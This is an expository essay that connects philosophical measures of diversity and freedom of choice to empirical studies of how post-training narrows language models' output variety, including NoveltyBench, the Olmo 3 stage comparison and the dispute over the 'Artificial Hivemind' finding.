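*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) measures a set's diversity by adding up the value of every attribute that at least one member has, instead of using distances. In Nehring and Puppe's later handbook chapter, *Diversity*, whales and rhinos together are worth less than the sum of their separate values because they share the attribute "mammal", which counts only once. Likewise, a second quick-repair slogan adds the value of its wording but not of its promise, which the first slogan already makes. An owner can weight each attribute by how much it matters to them, giving rhythm a high weight for a window sign and none for a copywriter's brief.

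Nehring and Puppe's approach also shows a limit of every measure that uses only pairwise similarities. Suppose slogans are described by four yes-or-no features, such as whether they joke, rhyme, mention a price or name the neighbourhood. Adapted to slogans, Nehring and Puppe's example gives two lists of four in which every pair within a list differs in exactly two features. In the first list, every feature is present in some slogans and absent from others, but no slogan in the second list rhymes. If all pairs that differ in two features count as equally similar, the Vendi Score and the Leinster–Cobbold diversity are the same for both lists, even though an owner who wants a rhyme can find one only in the first.

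#### Looking at what people choose

Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, proposed measuring freedom by the entropy of the choices people actually make. For the popular vote in American presidential elections, entropy was highest in 1860 and 1912, at 1.87 bits, and lowest in Lyndon Johnson's 1964 landslide, at 0.98 bits. The economist Ken Binmore asked about an election between two politically identical candidates. Suppes answered that one should count types of candidate, defined by the properties that matter to voters. The two candidates are then of one type, so the entropy is zero however evenly the votes divide.

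Grouping by type deals with duplicates, but the measure still depends on whether people want different things. If every shop owner freely chose the quick-repair slogan from a varied list, the entropy would be zero. Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) point out that free people may all select the same option, while an undemocratic society could force people to select different ones. Suppes conceded part of this criticism, but thought that freedom deserves suspicion when it has almost no visible effect on the results.

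Mutual information corrects for variation in outcomes that people don't control. Rommeswinkel illustrates this with a simplified model of the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the 1950s. A passenger who refused to give up her seat might keep it or go to jail, depending on her race and on the driver. That variation raises the entropy of the outcomes, but the passenger doesn't control it, so the formula subtracts it. If people control their outcomes completely, the formula subtracts nothing and the result equals Suppes's measure.

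#### Why some philosophers still count

The philosopher Ian Carter defended measuring freedom by counting possible actions, which would give duplicates little weight without a separate correction. If a shop already sells one washing powder, a second brand adds little freedom, because the customer could already wash clothes and almost the only new action is taking the other box off the shelf. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, replies with two wine lists, one offering fifty varieties and the other fifty merlots. Drinking a Chianti doesn't make more further actions possible than drinking a merlot does, yet the mixed list is plainly more varied.

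Garnett still gives some weight to the number of options as well as their variety, because judgements of variety depend on what people care about. We consider "poet" and "pitcher" more different than "pitcher" and "shortstop" because we sort careers by the work involved rather than by first letter. Someone with unusual interests may sort them differently, and Garnett includes the number as a safeguard for people whose interests the standard sorting ignores.

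When one known person makes a single pick, this argument is a reason to ask that person how to sort the options, but not a reason to count the pick as log2 k bits. The argument is stronger when a program removes near-duplicates before anyone sees them, because the owner who wanted ten wordings for the window would then receive only one.

Joseph Raz argued that autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options rather than as many options as possible. Some philosophers object that it can also require access to bad options. By Raz's standard, two good and different slogans could be adequate even when fifty rewordings of one slogan are not.

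### Wanted repetition and worthless variety

Repetition does no harm if the common answer is the one the person wants. Ten copies of "Paris" serve someone who asks for the capital of France, and replacing nine of them with wrong cities would raise every diversity score without helping anyone. This is a sound objection to using diversity to measure how good a list is, but it does not give the person more credit for picking from the list.

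The two main measures of selection give different results for the list with nine wrong cities. Picking "Paris" from it scores 3.32 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, because a random draw would be right only one time in ten. The mutual information between goal and answer is zero if everyone who asks wants the right city and recognises it. Padding a list with obviously bad options can inflate Yudkowsky's measure but not the mutual information, because nobody would choose those options.

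People do not always know beforehand whether the common answer is the one they want. Garnett compares alternatives to insurance. Someone sure that a blue car is their best means of transport may be mistaken, and a train protects them against that mistake better than a red car does. Similarly, an owner who expects to prefer a slogan about quick repairs may change their mind after seeing one about the neighbourhood.

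The normal model shows roughly how good the unfamiliar option has to be. Suppose the owner has one slogan and can add another. A near-duplicate of the same average quality, with a correlation of 0.9, raises the expected value of the better slogan by 0.18 standard deviations. An independent slogan that is on average a full standard deviation worse raises it by 0.20, because it sometimes turns out to be better. An independent slogan that is on average three standard deviations worse adds less than 0.01.

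## How many different answers post-trained models give

An unfamiliar option can help the owner only if the model writes one. Researchers measure how often that happens by giving a model the same prompt many times and counting the different kinds of answer.

### Kinds in ten answers

The most direct count comes from *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that different people would answer in many different ways. The researchers wrote 100 of the prompts, which ask for a random choice (the roll of an imaginary 20-sided die), one of many correct facts (a capital city in Africa), creative writing or an opinion. The other 1,000 come from a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4o selected the prompts with many valid answers, and its classifications matched human labels on 85 percent of a sample of 100.

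Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names does not count as different, so both versions belong to the same kind. Zhang and colleagues applied this rule by hand to 1,100 pairs of answers, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier agreed with the human label on 79 of the 100 test pairs. (An appendix gives 71 percent, but the paper reports the same F1 score, another measure of accuracy, with both figures, and that score fits only 79.) A program then takes a model's ten answers in order, compares each with a random member of every kind found so far, and adds it to the first kind that matches or starts a new kind if none does.

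The test covered 20 post-trained models, with ten independent answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Average kinds in ten answers | Ceiling in bits | Utility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 0.82 | 2.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 1.03 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 1.53 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 1.68 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 2.50 | 4.63 |
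| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.75 | 2.81 |

Choosing among kinds of answer can convey at most the base-two logarithm of the number of kinds, in bits. This ceiling assumes the person cares about exactly the differences the classifier recognises. Ten GPT-4o answers contain 2.88 kinds on average, which gives an estimated ceiling of about 1.5 bits instead of the nominal 3.32. The true average ceiling across prompts is somewhat lower, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. For example, if half the prompts produced one kind and the other half 4.76, the average count would still be 2.88, but the average ceiling would be only 1.13 bits.

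Classifier errors probably pull the counts towards the middle. If the classifier had a one-in-five chance of misjudging each pair, independently of the others, ten answers of one kind would score about 2.0 on average, and ten answers of ten kinds would score 5.5. Some models scored below 2.0 and others above 5.5, so the real errors must be less evenly spread and may fall mostly on borderline pairs. The large differences between models are still more reliable than the exact counts.

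The utility score also takes quality into account. A reward model rates each answer, repeats score zero, and each position in the list carries 80 percent of the weight of the one before. A model that gave one perfect answer and then repeated it nine times would score 2.2. Llama 3.2 1B produced more than twice as many kinds of answer as GPT-4o but had a lower utility score, which means many of its answers were poor.

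### What the human answers establish

Eight people from the researchers' institution also answered the 100 hand-written prompts, and they gave more varied answers than most of the leading models did. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while the five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper all recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. GPT-4o's five printed rolls of the 20-sided die all fall between 13 and 17.

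This shows that one model, asked repeatedly, varies less than a small group of colleagues, but not that it varies less than one person would. Zhang and colleagues note that any one person would probably recommend the same car every time. They also expect a more mixed group to disagree more, so they treat their human figure as a lower bound. However, the people answering were members of the research team who knew the test was about variety, which may have encouraged unusual answers. The benchmark has no human answers to its 1,000 prompts from real users, and it does not measure how much variety those users wanted.

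### Names and poems from newer models

Newer models have since replaced all 20 of these. Evidence on models from 2026 comes from narrower tasks, such as naming the characters in a story. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Every model had to work five given pictures or words into each story. The researchers then calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name.

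With no special instructions, the chance that two random characters shared a name was 7.3 percent on average, equivalent to about 14 equally common names (the Hill number of order 2). Models released in the same year differed widely. The chance was 18.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, equivalent to 5.3 names, and 3.8 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano, equivalent to 26. Among the 45 pairs formed by ten random characters, about 8.5 would match with the Gemini model and 1.7 with the GPT model.

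Popularity among parents does not fully explain these names. Leo is the most popular name in the French civil registry, with 0.7 percent of births, but 16.6 percent of the characters in the French stories were called Leo. In the other three languages, none of the five most common names in the stories were in the registry's top five.

The models could produce many more names than they normally used. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 favourite names, matches among the old favourites nearly vanished, but new favourites replaced them, such as "Hemlock", which Google's Gemma 3 used 44 times. The share of English names that appear in official records also fell, from 52 to 20 percent. A program that asked for five sets of names per story and rejected names already in frequent use worked much better. It reduced the chance of a match to 0.4 percent, the same chance as drawing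 from 250 equally common names, and 44 percent of the English names still appeared in official records.

A model can give its characters better names without writing more kinds of story. NoveltyBench does not count stories as different if only the names change, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues say their results do not show the plots becoming more varied.

Poems also combine a large repertoire with heavy repetition. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), 16 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 wrote 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. The word "light" appeared in more than 40 percent of every model's poems. Other habits were specific to one model family, such as the use of "plea", which appeared in 26 to 53 percent of poems by the Gemma 3 models but in at most 2 percent of poems by any other model.

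Openings matter more in a short list because a reader notices them at once. Mistral's Ministral 3 models began 16.8 percent of their poems with "in twilight's hush". At that rate, about half of all sets of ten independent poems would contain at least two with this opening.

Yet every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, in at least 9,817 different pairs. The most common 1 percent of rhyming pairs made up between 31 and 50 percent of all rhymes, compared with 12 percent in a collection of published human poems. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems and the top 1 percent of pairs tends to cover a larger share in larger collections. The human poems are also professional work.

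The amount of repetition also depended on the form. Two haiku by the same model on the same subject shared an average of 16 percent of their distinct content words, while two couplets shared 8 percent. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are "lazy" rather than incapable. That distinction matters little to a person with a list of ten, since a rhyme that turns up once in ten thousand poems will almost never be on the list.

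### Before and after post-training

To see whether post-training causes the repetition, researchers compare a post-trained model with the base model it came from. Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarize an early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024), as finding that RLHF made outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) did. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, this loss of variety occurred both among repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

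NoveltyBench had suggested that model size might be responsible, because larger models in a family often gave fewer kinds of answer. Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.66 kinds with 2 billion parameters, 3.25 with 9 billion and 3.03 with 27 billion. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model gave every story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, such as location and genre, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels.

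The larger base models wrote more varied stories than the smaller ones, so size alone does not reduce variety. But after post-training, the larger models' stories were less varied than the smaller models'. Springer and colleagues found that the more closely a model had learned to match its post-training examples, the less varied its stories were. Larger models match the examples more closely, which would explain the reversal. More post-training examples also reduced variety.

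### Three ways of training one model

Most developers do not publish the intermediate versions of their models, so outsiders cannot tell which stage of post-training does the damage. The developers of Olmo 3 do publish them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model. They belong to three lines:

- *Think* writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
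- *Instruct* answers directly. It started from the fine-tuned version of Think and then had its own fine-tuning, on examples from several sources, including three GPT models.
- *RL-Zero* skipped the examples and went straight to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Think and Instruct also went through *direct preference optimization* (DPO) and then reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

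Every version gave 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries and programs to stories and questions about contested values. The study used four measures of diversity: the variety of word sequences, the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, how much the answers imply or contradict one another, and the Vendi Score. It removed Think's written reasoning before measuring, so the results describe only the final answers. The table gives the change in mean pairwise distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

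| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost nearly all its variety at the first stage. Instruct's second round of fine-tuning restored some of what Think had lost (a median of 40 percent across the tasks), but DPO then removed much of it again. The study attributes this difference to the training examples, since Think's came from two teacher models, which supply a narrower range of answers than the many sources used for Instruct. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples' sources, because the two lines also differ in their starting points, their subject matter and whether their examples include reasoning. Both lines also finished with about the same amount of variety,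 so broader examples delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

RL-Zero's 93 percent is less impressive than it looks, because that line changed little in other ways too. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's 97 percent of the time. The Vendi Score for 16 stories was 6.9 for the base model and 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. These scores use raw cosine similarities, so they are better for comparing versions than for calculating selection bits.

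Stories also show why counting words can mislead. On the writing task, Think's stories became more varied in wording (the score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more similar in meaning (the mean distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20). They still described different events, as the measure of implication and contradiction hardly changed.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. The study checked this by measuring variety among only the correct answers, using tasks where a program can verify them. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10 percent of the loss remained among correct answers, so post-training had mostly removed programs that did not work. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions such as a length limit, 83 percent of the loss remained, so someone choosing among answers that all obey the instructions would have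 noticeably less to choose from.

### Whether written reasoning is to blame

The researchers tested whether reasoning caused the Think models' repetition, since working through a problem might always lead to the same conclusion. They made the models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, and concluded that this did not restore any variety.

Their tables support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the mean distance between summaries was 0.353 for the base model and 0.161 for Think. Without reasoning, Think's distance rose to 0.323, recovering 84 percent of the difference. The recovery was 69 percent for one set of news articles and 21 percent for another. Quality also fell. On TL;DR, the judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 38 percent of the time with reasoning and 12.5 percent without it, so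 some of the recovered variety probably came from worse summaries.

The study of character names ran a similar comparison on four model families that can answer with or without reasoning. Turning reasoning on did not make the names more varied, and if anything made matches slightly more common.

### Narrow examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to make the example answers as probable as possible. If 80 percent of the example slogans are about speed, a model that learns the examples perfectly will write about speed 80 percent of the time, even if the base model did so 20 percent of the time. Developers want the model to learn what a helpful answer looks like, but it also learns which subjects the examples happen to favour.

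Springer and colleagues tested this directly by using a large set of labelled short stories to make training sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. They made similar sets with different numbers of narrative personas. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model with 2.5 billion parameters wrote stories about as varied as its training set. This is stronger evidence than the Olmo comparison because the researchers deliberately changed the variety of the examples.

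Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno linked one open model's recurring stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

If the choice of subject is what narrows the output, a model that learns everything else from the examples should keep its variety. Springer and colleagues built such a model by adding short annotations to its training text, for instance "LOCATION: Baghdad":

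1. During the original training on ordinary text, an annotation precedes each passage, so the model learns to predict a wide range of subjects.
2. During fine-tuning, an annotation precedes each example answer, but the model learns only from the answer. The examples therefore teach it how to write about a subject without directly teaching it which subjects to prefer.
3. In use, the model first writes an annotation and then an answer that fits it.

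With 2.5 billion parameters, the ordinary base model had a story entropy of 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 6.88. The annotated model had an entropy of 8.30 after the same kind of fine-tuning, closing about 85 percent of the gap. Smaller annotated models closed less of the gap, 73 percent with 0.6 billion parameters and 56 percent with 1 billion. Accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

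The annotated model needs to write its annotation first. Without that step, the largest model's entropy fell to 7.01, close to the result of ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the idea that most of the loss lies in the choice of subject. However, the method requires training a model from scratch. The largest model tested is also small by current standards, and the experiments did not include preference training.

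### Familiar answers and amplified preferences

Preference training can narrow a model's output even when the examples are varied. One proposed reason is *typicality bias*, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Mozo Quesada and colleagues credit this explanation to Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (not the NoveltyBench team), who also proposed the prompting method verbalized sampling.

A slight bias can have a large effect. Suppose a base model is equally likely to write a familiar slogan or an unusual one, and the two are equally good, but raters prefer the familiar one 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on these ratings will give it a slightly higher score. Reinforcement learning then raises the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the theoretical optimum,

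new odds = old odds × (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 1, the familiar slogan ends up with a probability of 60 percent, the same as its share of the raters' preferences. If β is 0.1, the setting behind Slocum and colleagues' example of an 80–20 split among raters, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The familiar slogan now has a probability of 98.3 percent, and only 16 percent of sets of ten independent draws would include the unusual one.

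Typicality bias determines which answer the model favors here, but most of the narrowing happens because the penalty is small. A small penalty would amplify any other consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, in the same way. If the two slogans had exactly equal scores, the optimum would leave their odds unchanged.

The evidence is mixed on which stage of post-training reduces variety. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After the whole process, all the answers had the same meaning for between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Olmo's Instruct line fits this account: on the same test, it lost 8 percent of its variety at fine-tuning and 48 percent at DPO. But Think lost 66 percent at fine-tuning and only 13 percent at DPO. Raters'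 preferences cannot have directly affected the fine-tuning stage, which used no comparisons between answers. They may have affected it indirectly, because the two models that wrote Think's examples had themselves been post-trained.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* suggests that DPO had little diversity left to remove from Think, because a model whose outputs have already narrowed gives DPO only a weak training signal. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study did not test it separately.

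### Rewarding answers for being different

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer on its own. If a model writes eight good slogans about speed, all eight get high scores, and a slogan about thrift gets no extra credit for being the only one on that theme. Li, Zhang and colleagues changed the reward to test whether this matters in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025).

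The Darling method has the model write eight answers to each prompt. A classifier decides which answers mean the same thing, and Darling multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. In an example with four jokes about programming, two play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two thirds of its score, while the remaining two jokes keep their full scores.

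Li and colleagues trained two post-trained Llama models in this way and counted the kinds in ten answers to the NoveltyBench prompts.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.28 | 2.95 |
| Reward for quality only | 2.08 | 2.31 |
| Reward for quality times difference | 5.49 | 4.26 |

For the smaller model, the ceiling on a pick was 2.4 bits without further training, 1.1 bits with the quality reward and 2.5 bits with the combined reward. The combined reward also gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval, a quality test in which a judge model compares answers. The win rate was 55 percent with the combined reward, 49 percent with the quality reward and 32 percent without further training.

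So reinforcement learning does not have to reduce variety if the reward for each answer takes the other answers into account. The experiment cannot show how much of the original loss of variety came from typicality bias, the preference for familiar answers, because a reward for being different would counteract both that bias and the effect of scoring each answer alone.

The real gain in variety may also be smaller than the measured gain. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's, so they trained the models on nearly the same measure they later used to test them. In one printed example, the prompt asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and for no explanation. Before the training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of reasons.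 Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but a shopper who only wants to know where to look has three options.

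## The dispute over whether different models converge

If one model keeps producing promises of quick repairs, the owner could send the same request to several models. Companies that run idea contests take a similar approach, because people who work separately tend not to repeat one another much. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) suggests that mixing ideas from different vendors' models might have the same benefit. That depends on whether the models tend to produce different ideas.

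The earlier model with four kinds of slogan writes about quick repairs 80 percent of the time and saving money 10 percent. Ten of its slogans contain 2.45 kinds on average. Replacing five of them with slogans from a second model that has the same probabilities leaves the average at 2.45. If the second model instead writes about saving money 80 percent of the time and quick repairs 10 percent, the average rises to 2.80. Nearly all of this gain comes from money-saving slogans, which are now almost certain to appear, while the other two kinds are as rare as before.

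Adding a model can also reduce variety. A model that wrote about all four subjects equally often would produce 3.77 kinds in ten slogans, on average. Replacing five of those slogans with five from the first model lowers the average to 3.49.

So the owner needs to know both how much each model repeats itself and whether different models repeat the same ideas. Even if each model mostly proposes one idea, their combined list can still be varied if that idea differs between models.

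### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined both questions. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that users had sent to GPT-4 models, such as one for a short poem about watching a sunset. For 100 of these requests, they drew 50 answers from each of more than 70 models and compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

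When a single model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues named this combination of repetition within models and convergence between them the "Artificial Hivemind".

Of 100 prompts checked from the collection, 89 had several valid answers, according to most of the people who judged each one. Yet the models' answers were nearly as similar on the most open prompts as on the rest. The average similarity was 0.800 for prompts where at least one judge saw room for more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the others.

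Another test pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and selected the 50 most similar. These would all come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers, and from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable, as in a random sample. On average, they came from about eight. Jiang and colleagues took this as evidence of strong convergence, but eight is closer to one than to 22. The test also covers only the most similar 4 percent of the answers, so it shows that models overlap but not how much of their output does.

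Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models does not guarantee variety. They are mainly concerned with developers who train new models on the outputs of existing ones, but the warning applies equally to someone assembling a list of proposals.

### How similar different ideas already are

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different prompts, which is usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air. Two people's answers to the same prompt would also be far more alike than such a pair.

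In a September 2026 reanalysis, critics therefore measured how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues shared the answers of 43 models for the reanalysis. The critics separated the ideas in two ways. First, a clustering program grouped the answers to 50 prompts by their embeddings. Second, a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer one main idea. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second.

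| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, whatever the ideas | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, separated by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, separated by a language model | 54% | 20% |

The first row comes from the original study's test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. The study's figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high.

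Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt in the same language and format. But pairs in the original study still exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, which suggests that many of the study's pairs share an idea.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the effective number of ideas (of order 2) among one model's answers. If no two answers from a model shared an idea, between 54 and 61 percent of pairs would exceed the 0.7 threshold. For the figure to reach 81 percent, at least half the pairs must share an idea, even if every such pair exceeds the threshold. The effective number is therefore about two at most. This estimate assumes that different ideas from one model are no more alike than different ideas from the whole pool, and that the two studies' prompts and models are comparable. A model's habitual phrasing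 could make its different ideas look more alike, which would raise the limit.

Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to whether an individual pair shares an idea. When one pair shares an idea and another does not, the first has the higher cosine about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Treating every pair above 0.8 as near-duplicates will therefore discard some different ideas and keep some repeats.

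A weakness of the critics' baseline is that it uses only answers written by models. If models phrase different ideas similarly, this raises the baseline and hides some of the convergence. Measuring this effect would require human answers to the same prompts. The critics tried to collect some for three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

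They did confirm the original measurement of repetition within a model. They asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on twelve topics, and the average similarity within a model was 0.805. Most of these models were newer than those in the original study, so the repetition persists in newer releases.

### Time as a river

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues originally reported that the answers of 25 models "form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

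The reanalysis tested this by labelling what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers from its 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, 18.4 percent to a sculptor, 16.4 percent to a pickpocket and 13.6 percent to a weaver. These percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers contained several metaphors.

The effective number of comparisons depends heavily on how one counts those answers. Of the 750, 617 gave a single metaphor and 132 gave a list to choose from, with an average of 4.6 comparisons per list. The remaining answer contained a comparison but nothing further about time, so it is excluded. Splitting up the lists gives 1,229 comparisons, half of which come from the 132 lists.

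| What the count covers | River's share | Effective number (order 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,229 comparisons, with lists split up | 49.1% | 6.23 |
| The 617 answers with a single metaphor | 85.1% | 1.86 |

The lists raise the effective number in two ways. A list can include a river only once, so its other entries must differ. Lists also contain unusual comparisons that models almost never choose when they give only one. Of the 37 comparisons in the pool, 26 never appeared in a single-metaphor answer.

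For someone who wants a metaphor, the relevant figure is 1.86 if each answer offers only one. Ten such answers drawn at random from the pool contain about 2.3 different comparisons on average, so the choice among them can carry roughly 1.2 bits instead of the nominal 3.32. In one set out of five, all ten answers compare time to a river.

The figure of 6.23 applies when someone splits all the lists into individual comparisons, pools these with the single metaphors and draws from the pool. Few people see options this way. Someone who receives one complete list, with the average 4.6 comparisons, can choose among them directly, and that choice can carry about 2.2 bits. One list may therefore offer more choice than ten separate answers.

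Ten answers can also contain more than ten options. If two of them are lists of average length, the person sees about 17 metaphors, so the nominal number of options is about 17.

Whether a person gets a list depends largely on the model. Only five of the 15 models produced lists. Three Gemini models gave them in more than 80 percent of their answers, and the five OpenAI models never did. Adding a Gemini model to the pool could therefore enlarge the option set even if its most common metaphor were the same as the other models'.

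#### The original answers

The critics also labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared, 50 from each of 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of these answers and weaving in only 3.3 percent. The answers had one dominant comparison and many rare ones, so the description of two main clusters was wrong.

That correction does not make the answers more varied. Among the 1,995 answers with a single comparison, 92 percent used a river, so the effective number of order 2 is at most 1.18. Two equally common clusters would have an effective number of 2.

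The answers also support the claim that different models share a favourite. At least 35 of the 43 models used a river in half or more of their 50 answers. Only 210 of the 2,150 answers had no river, and any model that used one in fewer than half its answers would account for at least 26 of those, so there can be at most eight such models.

The apparent second cluster came from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. The plot keeps only the two directions in which the answers vary most, which account for about 18 percent of the variation in the shared answers. Clustering programs that used more of the information usually found more than two groups. Their counts ranged from 4 to 44 at the main settings, and some coarser settings gave two. Labels based on the text are firmer evidence than these counts, although they also depend on how finely one divides the comparisons. For instance, treating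 an ocean or a tide as a kind of river would lower the effective number.

Time was also an unusually repetitive topic. In a separate check of 100 answers on each of the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 68 percent of answers about time but 23 percent of those about nature. The effective number of ideas was 1.6 for time, 4.9 for nature and 3.3 on average.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so language models that favor the comparison may be repeating a common human metaphor. The models' answers alone cannot show whether people would choose it less often if asked the same question.

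#### What changed in the original paper

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They now describe two visually prominent regions in the two-dimensional picture and acknowledge that answers to different prompts are not a matched baseline. These changes meet two of the main criticisms. But their discussion of limitations still calls the division between river and weaver a clear pattern, and the abstract still describes the outputs of different models as "strikingly similar".

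The revised paper also says that its evidence does not establish what causes the convergence. The critics conclude that the published evidence does not settle whether the Artificial Hivemind is real, though they do not claim that models are diverse. They also reject the original paper's argument that only changes in training can solve the problem.

### Comparisons with human answers

In October 2026, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues supplied a human baseline in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, though for a different set of prompts. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a collection of conversations written by volunteers, with about three human answers to each prompt. They drew 50 answers to every prompt from each of 23 open-weight models and used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

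| Who wrote the two answers | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because no person answered twice. In 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than different people's answers were. The eight exceptions each involved one of two very small models that wrote incoherent text in some languages. The people's answers were more alike than the models' in only one language, Basque.

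This is good evidence that different models resemble one another more than people do, but some of the resemblance may have nothing to do with ideas. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. When Davey and colleagues cut all answers to 500 characters, the difference between one model and several people barely changed. They did not repeat this check for the comparison between different models, and they measured that comparison with only one embedding model.

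Writing style probably also explains part of the difference. With the same embedding model, the critics found that model-written answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Davey and colleagues' human answers had an average similarity of only 0.657, although some of them must have expressed the same idea. The prompts differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

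*emb-diversity* (2026) measured style and meaning separately in about 800 human essays and 800 model essays on the same topics. The Vendi Scores for meaning were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models, while the scores for style were 3.3 and 1.57. This supports the idea that models differ from people more in how they write than in what they write about. It does not show that models give varied answers to a single question, because the essays covered many topics, which alone would make both collections varied.

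Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, used a task that leaves less room for style. They asked 102 people and seven models from different makers for creative uses of common objects such as a fork or a pair of trousers. The average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.459 between two models' lists and 0.738 between two people's lists. When they kept only the one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 and 0.850. This cut the difference by about half, and sentence structure and phrase length cannot explain the rest. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

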